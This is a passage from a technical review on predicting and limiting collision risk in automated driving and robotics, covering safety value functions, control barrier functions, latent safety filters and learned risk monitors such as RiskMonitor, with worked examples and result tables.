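Suppose the human driver in a recording pulled out of a side road, and a car on the main road slowed to let them in. A candidate action that waits a second longer before pulling out looks safe, because the recorded car slows down anyway. In reality, its driver would have seen nobody pulling out and kept going. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this mistake with their two cars at a crossing.

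The benchmark also ignores most collisions where another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, because a replayed vehicle can't brake in response. This is reasonable for scoring, but a network trained on these labels learns to give little weight to traffic behind the car, so it predicts no risk for full braking with a lorry behind.

*NAVSIM* provides some evidence that the problem is mild, because its score predicted closed-loop results about equally well whether the other vehicles in the closed-loop test replayed their recordings or reacted. But the reacting vehicles kept to the centre of their lanes and used a simple car-following formula. This let them slow down for a car ahead, but it did not model drivers who misread the ego vehicle's intentions or refuse to let it in. SparseDriveV2's weak results for giving way are consistent with interaction being a real difficulty, although they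 do not isolate the cause.

The second version of NAVSIM partly addresses this problem. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), it also tests the planner on follow-up scenes, giving the most weight to those closest to where the first trajectory ended. Software generates these scenes beforehand, so they only approximate what would have followed a particular action. A more direct solution is to predict the other road users' behavior separately for each candidate, using a model that has learned how they respond to an imposed action. This multiplies the computation by the number of candidates and requires data that includes the unusual actions. In the meantime, frequent replanning limits the effect of a wrong prediction about another driver, since the planner can correct it at the next step if there is still room.

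A candidate action can look safe but leave the vehicle too little room to avoid a collision after it ends. At 20 m/s, a 2-second look-ahead covers 40 m, but a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road needs 67 m to stop. Every candidate looks safe until stopped traffic is 40 m away, and by then braking can no longer prevent the collision. The planner therefore needs a safety value function, which estimates whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision after the candidate's last action.

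## Turning collision labels into limits on steering and braking

A vehicle that has not hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a robotics textbook by Steven LaValle, gives the example of a robot vehicle travelling at 100 km/h with a large wall 2 m ahead. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines as a state from which a collision eventually follows, whatever the robot does. A camera image taken 2 m from the wall shows no contact, so a model trained to recognise collisions in progress would classify it as safe.

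A stationary vehicle facing a wall is in an inevitable collision state only if it already touches the wall. If it is moving toward the wall at speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $b$ and no room to steer, it is in such a state whenever the wall is closer than its stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$. With $b$ = 8 m/s², that distance is 25 m at 20 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s.

Such states turn up in tests of driving software. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into the path of the ego vehicle in recorded scenes and checks whether braking at up to 8 m/s² could still prevent the collision. When the object was half a second ahead, braking could not prevent it in 22% of the scenes from one dataset and 28% from another. At longer lead times, braking was always enough. Low speeds probably explain why most of the half-second cases were avoidable, since a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop for a stationary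 object half a second ahead at speeds up to 8 m/s (29 km/h). The check leaves out steering, so swerving might have prevented some of the collisions that braking could not.

*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) includes steering. For each recorded moment, it searches for a path the vehicle could have taken to avoid everyone else, and labels the collision unavoidable if there is none. The search uses the other vehicles' later movements, so it cannot run in a moving car.

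### Margin functions and safety value functions

A margin function $\ell(s)$ depends on the current state $s$ of the vehicle and its surroundings, and is negative if a failure such as a collision has already happened. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the gap $d$ can serve as the margin. A collision label gives only the sign of the margin.

The label also has to describe the current situation. Nexar's labels cover the seconds before a collision, so they partly reflect how the recorded drivers reacted. Shevtekar and colleagues' motorcycle labels mark windows that contain a collision. These labels were a poor basis for forecasting but are close to the labels required for a margin function.

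A safety value function $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the vehicle will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. It is negative in every inevitable collision state. If $f(s,a)$ is the state one time step after action $a$, then

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

The maximum picks the action that leads to the highest $V$, and the minimum keeps the present margin if that is smaller. Because $V$ appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation, which software can solve by repetition. It starts with $V = \ell$, and in each round it computes the right-hand side for every state and uses the result as the new $V$. After one round, $V$ is negative wherever a collision is unavoidable within one step. After 20 rounds, the same holds for 20 steps, and eventually $V$ stops changing.

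For the car and the stationary obstacle, with braking as the only option, the solution is $V = d - v^2/(2b)$, the gap left after an emergency stop. At 30 m and 20 m/s, this is 30 − 25 = 5 m. If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second, $V$ stays at 5 m, but if it coasts, $V$ falls to 3 m. The solution satisfies the equation here because the smaller of the current gap (30 m) and the value after the best action (5 m) is 5 m.

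The value function scores each action as if the safest continuation will follow, so it can label a swerve safe even when none of a planner's sampled trajectories includes that continuation.

It is difficult to compute. With 100 grid points for each quantity that describes the state, four quantities need 100 million entries and six need a trillion. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) puts the limit of such methods at about six quantities.

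Four numbers are enough to describe two cars on a motorway: their relative position and speed, each measured along and across the road. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) computed a table in advance that gives a value for each combination of these numbers, so the car only has to look it up. They assumed the other driver does the worst possible thing at every moment. If the value is positive under this assumption, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision within the time considered, provided the model of the cars' motion is right. But few drivers try to cause a crash, so the table also flags many harmless situations. Wang and colleagues therefore used it only to rule out danger. For the remaining cases, a neural network predicts the other car's acceleration, and the software calculates a collision probability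 from that.

### A braking limit for one obstacle

A safety filter passes on a proposed action, or changes it if it would lead to danger. The simplest version passes on the planner's actions unchanged until $V$ reaches zero and then takes the safest action. In the example, the car could continue at 20 m/s until the obstacle was 25 m away, and the filter would then brake as hard as possible.

A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, and require that

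$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a rate that the designer chooses. When $h$ is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

The gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks at speed $v$, and the speed changes at the acceleration $a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v\,a}{b}.$$

Substituting this into the condition and solving for $a$ gives

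$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

A controller can enforce this limit. The table gives its value at 20 m/s, with $b$ = 8 m/s² and $\alpha$ = 1 per second.

| Gap $d$ | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | +22 m/s² | no restriction in practice |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | the car may not speed up |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | gentle braking |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² | hard braking |
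| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | full braking |
| 20 m | −5 m | −10 m/s² | more than the brakes can do |

A classifier of present collisions would label all six rows "safe", because the car is not touching anything in any of them.

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the planner's. At 30 m, it raises a proposed deceleration of 3 m/s² to 6 m/s² but leaves a proposed 7 m/s² unchanged. If the planner's proposed braking stays too weak, the required deceleration rises from 6 to about 7.2 m/s², then falls as the car slows almost to a stop.

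The rate $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. With $\alpha$ = 0.2 per second, a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s has to start slowing down 125 m from the obstacle. With $\alpha$ = 5 per second, it can start at 29 m, which is almost the same as braking fully at the last moment.

With several limits and several controls, finding the closest permitted action is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

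The guarantee depends on the model behind $h$. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², then at a gap of 30 m $h$ is 30 − 50 = −20 m, and braking cannot prevent the collision. The controller therefore needs an estimate of $b$, which a collision-risk classifier does not output. This $h$ also ignores steering. At a gap of 20 m, $h$ is negative even if the next lane is free, whereas a value function that included steering would be positive.

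### Barriers from lidar points

The gap itself is not a safe substitute for the value function as the barrier. With $h = d$, the rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, a car doing 20 m/s satisfies this condition until the obstacle is 20 m away, but the car needs 25 m to stop.

This shortcut works for a robot that can stop instantly, because such a robot can avoid any collision that has not yet happened. Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* on a simulated robot that moves in any direction and whose velocity the controller sets directly.

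Each point where a beam from the robot's lidar hits an obstacle becomes an unsafe example. The software also labels a point safe if it lies a fixed distance back along the beam from the hit, towards the robot. A support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between two classes, then separates the two sets. Srinivasan and colleagues gave it an infinite penalty for classifying an unsafe point as safe and a finite one for the opposite mistake. The boundary therefore lies on the safe side of every measured obstacle point, and the classifier's signed score serves as the barrier.

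Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the robot never enters an obstacle if the lidar has mapped every obstacle densely enough beforehand. If the robot learns the barrier while it moves, the guarantee covers only the area it can currently sense. In ten simulated runs around five obstacles, the robot took nearly the same paths as one that knew the true barrier. The correlation between the paths averaged 0.99 when the robot learned the barrier beforehand and 0.92 when it learned the barrier while moving.

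A car cannot stop instantly, so it needs a barrier that also depends on speed. Lidar points labelled in this way contain no information about speed or braking.

### Learning a value function from images

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the latent safety filter, which learns the value function from camera images. A network compresses the images into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers used in place of position, speed and other state variables. A world model predicts how $z$ changes after each action. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as the margin function.

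Reinforcement learning then approximates the value function using sequences of actions played out inside the world model. A network called the critic learns $Q(z,a)$, the value if the robot takes action $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards, and another network learns to choose the safest action. The robot follows its normal policy while the value is positive and otherwise takes the safest action.

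Switching like this can prevent a robot from finishing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, therefore tried to use the learned value as a barrier. They looked for the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$Q(z,a) \ge \rho\,\max_{a'} Q(z,a'),$$

apart from a small allowance for learning errors. Here $\rho$ is the share of the value that must remain after one step. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second and steps of a tenth of a second, it would be 0.9. They found that the existing method produced value functions unsuited to this, partly because the margin function was a classifier.

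The classifier's training penalises safe images that score below a fixed positive level and failures that score above the corresponding negative level. Once every image meets its level, the penalty is zero, so training gives no incentive to score images close to failure lower than those far from it. The scores also need an upper and a lower limit for the fixed-point equation to have a unique solution. The resulting function is nearly flat on both sides of the boundary and jumps at it, which engineers call saturation.

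If the classifier outputs +1 for every safe state and −1 for every collision, the value function is +1 wherever the car can still avoid a collision and −1 elsewhere. In the braking example, it is +1 at both 30 m and 100 m. If the car coasts for a tenth of a second at 30 m, the value stays at +1, so the condition allows it. The classifier has made no mistakes, but the barrier is again a last-moment switch, because coasting breaks the condition only in the last step before the 25 m mark, when full braking is the only safe response.

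### A bound on steepness

Nakamura and colleagues describe this in terms of Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input, so it measures how steep the function can get. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the constants of the margin function and the value function, and $L_f$ that of the dynamics, which measures how far two nearby states can move apart in one step under the same action. Reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives distant events less weight. Nakamura and colleagues prove that if $\gamma L_f < 1$, then $L_V$ is at most $L_\ell$ or $k L_\ell$, whichever is larger, where

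$$k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}.$$

The proof compares the values of two nearby states. If the present margin determines the value, the two values differ by at most $L_\ell$ times the distance between the states. If the future determines it, they differ by at most $(1-\gamma)L_\ell + \gamma L_V L_f$ times that distance. Setting this factor equal to $L_V$ and solving gives $L_V = \frac{(1-\gamma)L_\ell}{1-\gamma L_f}$. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $L_f = 1.002$, the value function can be at most about 1.7 times as steep as the margin function.

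Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin function. The theorem shows only that a smooth margin is sufficient, because it sets an upper limit on steepness but no lower limit. The example with +1 and −1 is better evidence that a steep margin causes problems.

The condition $\gamma L_f < 1$ is also hard to meet. The braking car has an $L_f$ of about 1.05 when distance is in metres, speed is in metres per second and each step lasts a tenth of a second. That is too high for a discount factor of 0.995, although other units would lower it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in a learned latent space, and they treat the theorem as motivation for making the margin smoother.

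### The gradient penalty and mixed training data

To smooth the margin function without extra labels, they borrowed a technique from image generation. The software picks a safe latent state $z^+$ and a failed one $z^-$, and takes a random point $\hat z$ on the straight line between them. Training then minimises

$$\lambda_1\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(z^-)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(z^+)]\right) + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert\nabla \ell(\hat z)\rVert - \beta\right)^2\right] + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sign}}.$$

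The first term pushes the scores of safe and failed states apart. The second, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope between them close to a small target $\beta$, so the margin has to fall gradually from safe states to failed ones. The third penalises scores with the wrong sign. Without it, the function could shift up or down, and zero would no longer mark the boundary of failure.

The labels contain no distances, so the margin's gradual slope follows distances between latent states. The margin can therefore halve without the physical distance halving.

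The other problem was that the original method trains the critic mostly on the safest actions, but a barrier has to evaluate the actions that the normal policy proposes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore generated half of the training sequences with the normal policy and half with the safety policy.

### A simulated car and a bag of sweets

Their simulated car moves at constant speed on a small square map with two round obstacles, and the filter can change only how fast it turns. The policy, trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs without a filter. The table compares the two margin functions, each with a switching filter and a barrier filter. F1 combines precision and recall, with "safe" as the positive class.

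| | Plain classifier | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Largest change of margin in one step | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Average change to the turn rate, switching | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average change to the turn rate, barrier | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Reduction from using the barrier | 13% | 45% |
| Runs without a collision, either filter | 97% | 100% |

The two margin functions have nearly equal F1 scores, but the barrier reduced the size of the interventions much more with one than with the other. A developer who looked only at classification results would have missed this difference. The smoother margin labelled collisions as safe more often, in 1.0% of all states compared with 0.63% for the plain one.

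The 45% figure exaggerates the benefit of smoothing, because the switching filter used for comparison made larger corrections with the smooth margin than with the plain one. With the barrier filter, smoothing the margin reduced the average correction from 1.3 to 1.1, about 15%, and the corrections varied widely around both averages. The averages also cover only the moments when the filter intervened, so they don't show how often it did. Smoothing also made the filter adjustable, which is stronger evidence for it. When Nakamura and colleagues lowered $\rho$ from 0.95 to 0.7, the average correction rose from 1.1 to 1.3 with the smooth margin but stayed at 1.3 with the plain one.

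They then tested the method on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Each filter had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

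All three filters prevented every spill, but only the barrier with the smooth margin also raised the success rate. The other two stopped the arm in the trials that would otherwise have ended in a spill. The improvement depended on the starting position. Success rose from 0 to 100% where the policy always grasped the bag badly, but only from 15% to 40% where it sometimes grasped the bag well. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe motion, a barrier trained without the mixed data spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

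Even with no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5%. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee, because the latent state, the world model and the value function are all learned approximations. The proof that $h$ never becomes negative applies to the true value function and the true dynamics, so an error in any of the three networks can invalidate it.

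*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that good failure detection does not guarantee a good filter. The paper compared several vision networks as the basis for failure detectors and filters. In a simulated task where a toy car drives to a goal past hazards, failure scores based on one network, DINO, had a correlation of 0.93 with the truth, compared with 0.79 for another, VC1. But the car spent about 36 time steps per run in a hazard with the DINO filter and about 19 with the VC1 filter, compared with 61 without a filter. Both filters were also so cautious that the car reached its goal in about a quarter of the runs, whereas without a filter it always did.

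### Thirty-five classifiers and one barrier

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) compares a barrier directly with a collision classifier on a simulated seven-joint arm that must reach a target without touching a cylinder. The paper reproduces an earlier design in which the planner takes small steps through a latent space to reduce the sum of the distance to the target and a penalty for the predicted collision probability. The penalty is almost flat far from the obstacle and very steep close to it, so the planner often gets stuck.

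Their barrier is a network $B$ of the same size as the classifier, but without the final function that maps the output to a value between 0 and 1. They trained $B$ to be at least 1 for safe positions, to be at most −1 for collisions, and to lose at most a share $\alpha$ of its value in one step. For the last condition, they used steps from a planner that ignores obstacles.

When the arm plans a path, the software first computes a step towards the target. If $B$ falls below the permitted value $B_{\text{target}}$, the software shifts the step in the direction in which $B$ rises fastest, by the gradient $\nabla B$ times

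$$\kappa = \frac{B_{\text{target}} - B}{\lVert\nabla B\rVert^2}.$$

This would restore the limit exactly if $B$ were a straight slope. A separate geometric simulation then checks the finished path for contact.

| One fixed obstacle | Success | Reached the target | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, $\alpha$ = 0 | 46.8% | 56.4% | 88.2% |
| Barrier, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 75.6% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
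| Barrier, $\alpha$ = 1 | 58.0% | 99.0% | 58.4% |
| Best of 35 classifier settings | 63.6% | 79.4% | 68.2% |

With $\alpha$ = 0, $B$ is not allowed to fall, and the arm barely moved near the cylindrical obstacle. With $\alpha$ = 1, $B$ is allowed to lose its whole margin in one step, and the arm often hit the obstacle. The best intermediate setting beat the best classifier by 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with 500 scenarios per setting. When the obstacle could be in any of four places, the barrier did even better, with 83.8% success.

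However, the comparison may be unfair to the classifier. Ravula and Ramesh chose a small step size for both methods because the barrier's correction needs it, and they switched off the automatic weighting in the classifier's original design. With its original settings, the classifier succeeded in 70.5% of random scenes, more than its 63.6% with the single fixed obstacle.

With random obstacles, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0%, less than half the classifier's. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this partly to having too little training data for obstacles of every size and position. Another cause is that the barrier was trained on steps from a planner that ignores obstacles, while the corrected planner reaches different states. On average, $B$ was already negative (−0.28) before each correction. If $B$ is −0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the condition only requires $B$ to rise to −0.4, which still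 means a collision. Barriers are designed to keep a system safe, not to recover one that has already failed. Ravula and Ramesh suggest collecting new training steps from the corrected planner and repeating the training, but have not yet tested this.

### Filters that refuse safe actions

A filter that blocks every action prevents collisions but is useless. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied how much unnecessary restriction comes from the latent state itself. If a network encodes a safe scene and a dangerous one as the same latent state, any filter that uses this state has to allow or block the same actions in both.

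Mootz and colleagues group recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar movements. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the dangerous action only by refusing all ten. They define the overlap as the share of all safe actions that fall in cells containing both safe and dangerous actions. They prove that this is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse while still refusing every recorded dangerous action.

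The test is a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball to a goal past a block that is visible only in the camera image. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while it brakes to a stop afterwards. This label therefore accounts for braking distance, unlike a label for present contact.

Mootz and colleagues compared three places to use the labels: in a classifier added to a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, or in a separate image network for the filter. For a fair comparison, they set each filter's threshold at the eleventh-lowest of its danger scores for 598 known dangerous actions, so that each filter should accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

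| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate network | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all runs and the block in 11%. With the separate network, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. The world model's latent state did not encode the block's position, although the block was visible in its images. A world model learns to predict its own next state, and it can do so accurately even if that state omits something that matters for safety.

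All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the one built on the finished world model accepted 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. A car's safety filter could also meet its overall target while missing most of a rare kind of hazard. The 2% limit depends on future dangers resembling those used to set the threshold, which came from random actions rather than the planner's. These results come from one maze and one world model.

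Errors in the world model can also make a filter too permissive. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that if the model predicts harmless outcomes for dangerous actions, the value function overestimates safety and the filter intervenes too late. The paper proposes measuring the model's recent prediction errors, considering all the latent states within that range of error, and using the lowest value among them. This risk applies to driving because world models trained mainly on ordinary traffic seldom generate a collision even where one really happened, so a value function trained inside such a model would learn that most collisions are avoidable.

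### Tests closer to real driving

Most of this evidence comes from toy cars, mazes and robot arms. Small racing cars are one step closer to traffic. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), a controller for F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car, crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 m on average. With a filter based on a learned value function, it completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision and covered 187 m on average. Each run started from a state already verified as safe. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter when the driving policy is less confident. In early F1Tenth experiments, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions.

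Oh and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests, in which 83 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator. They raced a BMW around the Silverstone circuit against one slower opponent. The filter received 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the opponent, and adjusted steering, throttle and brakes 30 times a second. Training its value function took 12.8 million simulated steps and more than three weeks. The researchers programmed the training software to drive the car into dangerous situations, because a car restarted from a standstill would rarely have got into one.

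Some participants drove with a barrier filter, some with a filter that took over at the last moment, and some with none. Both filters used the same value function, so they differed only in how they intervened. The barrier filter improved safety and satisfaction over no filter without making drivers feel less in control. It was also at least as safe as the last-moment filter and gave drivers more control and comfort. However, the simulator's seat did not move, so drivers could judge how smooth the ride was only from the screen and the controls.

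This is good evidence that a learned value function can set useful limits on steering and braking at high speed, but it does not show that collision labels are enough to learn one. Oh and colleagues' margin function was the smaller of the distances to the track edge and to the opponent, both of which the simulator supplied exactly. The filter did not use camera images, and the weather, circuit and car types were the same in training and testing. Tabbara and colleagues did use camera images of one car following another in the CARLA simulator, but they tested only the failure classifier there and did not let a filter control the car. None of these studies trained a barrier on collision labels and then tested it on a full-size car in traffic.

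## Risk monitors for automated driving systems

A risk monitor scores the plans of an automated driving system but does not make plans. The planner controls the car until the risk score of its plan passes a threshold. This raises an alarm, which starts a fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a standstill. The classifier in this design only needs to produce a yes-or-no output, whereas safety filters can adjust an action by degrees. The people who design the fallback decide what the car does after an alarm.

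### Monitors and actuators

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommended splitting the software into an actuator and a monitor. The actuator is the learned software that drives. The monitor is a separate program that shuts the actuator down if its output or the vehicle's state is unsafe. The monitor must meet all the safety requirements, so a mistake by the actuator should at worst make the car drive badly or stop.

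The main reason for proposing risk monitors was that road tests alone can hardly prove learned software safe. New York's taxis had one crash with a death or serious injury per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does at least as well, the fleet would have to drive about 401 million miles without such a crash. A monitor can be a short conventional program that checks, for example, whether the vehicle is going too fast, and engineers already have methods for verifying such programs. An unmanned vehicle called APD used such a monitor.

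A driverless car still has to reach the roadside or stop in its lane, so shutting down the actuator is not enough. Koopman and Wagner call the manoeuvre a "safing mission" and compare it to diverting an aircraft. It lasts only seconds, so the fallback equipment can be simple and cheap. If a working fallback computer fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 10-second manoeuvre is about one in 360,000.

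The design calls for a monitor that does not use machine learning. Using a collision-risk classifier as the monitor loses part of the design's advantage, because the classifier's errors are as hard to rule out by testing as the planner's.

### Switching between two drivers

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained an early learned monitor as part of a method called SafeDAgger. They used a racing simulator with two drivers. The primary driver was a network that set the steering and brakes from a camera image. The reference driver was a hand-written program that received the car's exact position and speed and its distance to other cars.

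The monitor took the features in the primary network's last convolutional layer as input and predicted whether the network's steering angle would differ from the reference driver's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the reference driver took over. With these takeovers, the primary network drove the test tracks perfectly after ordinary imitation learning. The reference driver drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

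Zhang and Cho also used the monitor to choose training examples, retraining the primary network on the moments the monitor had flagged. After three rounds, the network drove perfectly without help.

The switch's good result depended on an excellent fallback. A developer with a reference driver this good for real roads would let it drive all the time, unless it was a human whose time was expensive. The monitor also detected disagreement about steering rather than danger. Its labels ignored braking, so a primary network that steered correctly but failed to slow down for a stopped car would have counted as safe.

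Zhang and Cho asked whether the monitor could drive the car on its own. To do so, it would have to pick the action that leads to the safest next state, but it has no model of which state follows from which action. They suggested giving it the action as an additional input, so that its output would approximate action-conditioned risk.

### RiskMonitor

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) adds a collision-risk classifier, RiskMonitor, to four existing planners: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. Each planner is a network that turns camera images into a path for the next 3 seconds. The planner's weights stay frozen, and RiskMonitor takes its internal features as input. These include a planning token, from which the planner computes the ego vehicle's path, and motion tokens for the other road users.

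RiskMonitor-T uses only the tokens and combines them by attention. RiskMonitor-G also receives the distance and direction from the planned position of the ego vehicle to the predicted position of each road user, at half-second intervals. It computes a separate score $r_a$ for each road user $a$ and adds the largest to the logit $z$ from the tokens:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z+\max_a r_a)}}.$$

It uses the maximum because one colliding road user is enough for a collision.

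The label is 1 if any road user, moving as in the recording, comes within 1 m of the ego vehicle on its planned path. The score therefore describes the plan rather than the recorded driver's actions. This avoids the stopped-queue problem, because a plan that continues into the queue is labeled 1 even though the human driver braked. As in other tests on recordings, other road users do not react to the plan.

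RiskMonitor adapts loss prediction, in which a second network predicts how large a model's training penalty will be. Earlier work applied this technique to simpler models, such as classifiers, and typically used regression. Xiong and colleagues rejected regression because the collision penalty in the four planners adds up the overlap between the ego vehicle and other road users but ignores speed. Scraping slowly along a parked car could produce a larger penalty than a brief crash at high speed. They instead trained RiskMonitor to predict only whether the penalty is above zero, so its score does not indicate how severe a collision would be.

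Only about 8% of the plans were positive. To compensate, Xiong and colleagues trained four networks, each on all the positives and a quarter of the negatives, and gave the positives extra weight. This makes the two classes count about equally in training, so a score of 0.5 should correspond to a probability of roughly 8%. Xiong and colleagues suggest calibrating the scores later by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. This scaling would leave a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it could not remove the distortion.

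The table compares both versions with a simple rule that checks whether the planner's own predictions for other road users come within 1 m of its plan. The test used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.08.

| Planner | ROC area: rule | ROC area: T | ROC area: G | Average precision: rule | Average precision: T | Average precision: G |
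|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GenAD | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The rule is usually right when it raises an alarm, but it detects only 45 to 61% of collisions and gives every plan that doesn't raise an alarm a score of zero. RiskMonitor-G ranks plans significantly better than the rule with all four planners. Its advantage in average precision is significant with every planner except SparseDrive.

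The rule's average precision is about the same as RiskMonitor-T's, so many of the collisions in a planner's plan can already be detected from its own predictions. Measuring the planner's uncertainty was less useful. Monte Carlo dropout on UniAD gave an area under the ROC curve of only 0.64, which fits the earlier argument that widely spread predictions do not necessarily mean danger.

A monitor that reads the planner's features can also miss objects that the planner misses. Between 11 and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones. With VAD, it caught 70% and 75%, so the weakness depends on the planner. UniAD passes on only the road users it is tracking, so RiskMonitor could not score the 1,369 of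 6,019 test moments in which UniAD tracked no vehicle. A classifier that works directly on video, such as BADAS, would not depend on UniAD's tracker, but it would not measure the risk of UniAD's plan.

### One false alarm every 30 seconds

One hazard can make several consecutive plans positive, so Xiong and colleagues also counted false alarms by event. An alarm event is an unbroken run of flagged plans. It is false if no plan that leads to a collision occurs during it or in the 3 seconds after it. A collision episode is an unbroken run of plans that lead to a collision. It counts as detected if an alarm sounds during it or in the 3 seconds before it, so an alarm late in the episode counts as a detection even if the car could no longer stop in time.

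The table gives the share of collision episodes that RiskMonitor-G detected at three rates of false alarms.

| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| VAD | 34% | 46% | 71% |
| GenAD | 48% | 69% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | 54% | 58% | 73% |

At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor misses about half of the episodes, and about two-thirds with VAD. Detecting 71 to 84% of the episodes raises the rate to one false alarm every 30 seconds. An area under the ROC curve of 0.90 gives a much more favorable impression than these detection and false-alarm rates.

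Even these figures come from planners that often produce dangerous plans. Each of the four planners starts a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, partly because the label counts any approach within 1 m. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, the 50 minutes of test driving contain about 100 false alarms and 67 to 115 collision episodes. If a planner made a dangerous plan only once in 1,000 hours, the same false-alarm rate would produce 120,000 false alarms for each dangerous plan.

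Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. Measuring it to within about 10% would take roughly 100 false alarms, and so roughly 100 hours of driving.

### Braking to a standstill

Xiong and colleagues then let the alarm control the brakes in the simulator that Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues describe in *NeuroNCAP* (2024). The simulator generates camera images from recorded drives and updates them as the ego vehicle moves. Each run contains one other vehicle, which the ego vehicle would hit after about 4 seconds if the ego vehicle kept its speed and steering. The other vehicle is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on in that lane, or crossing from the side.

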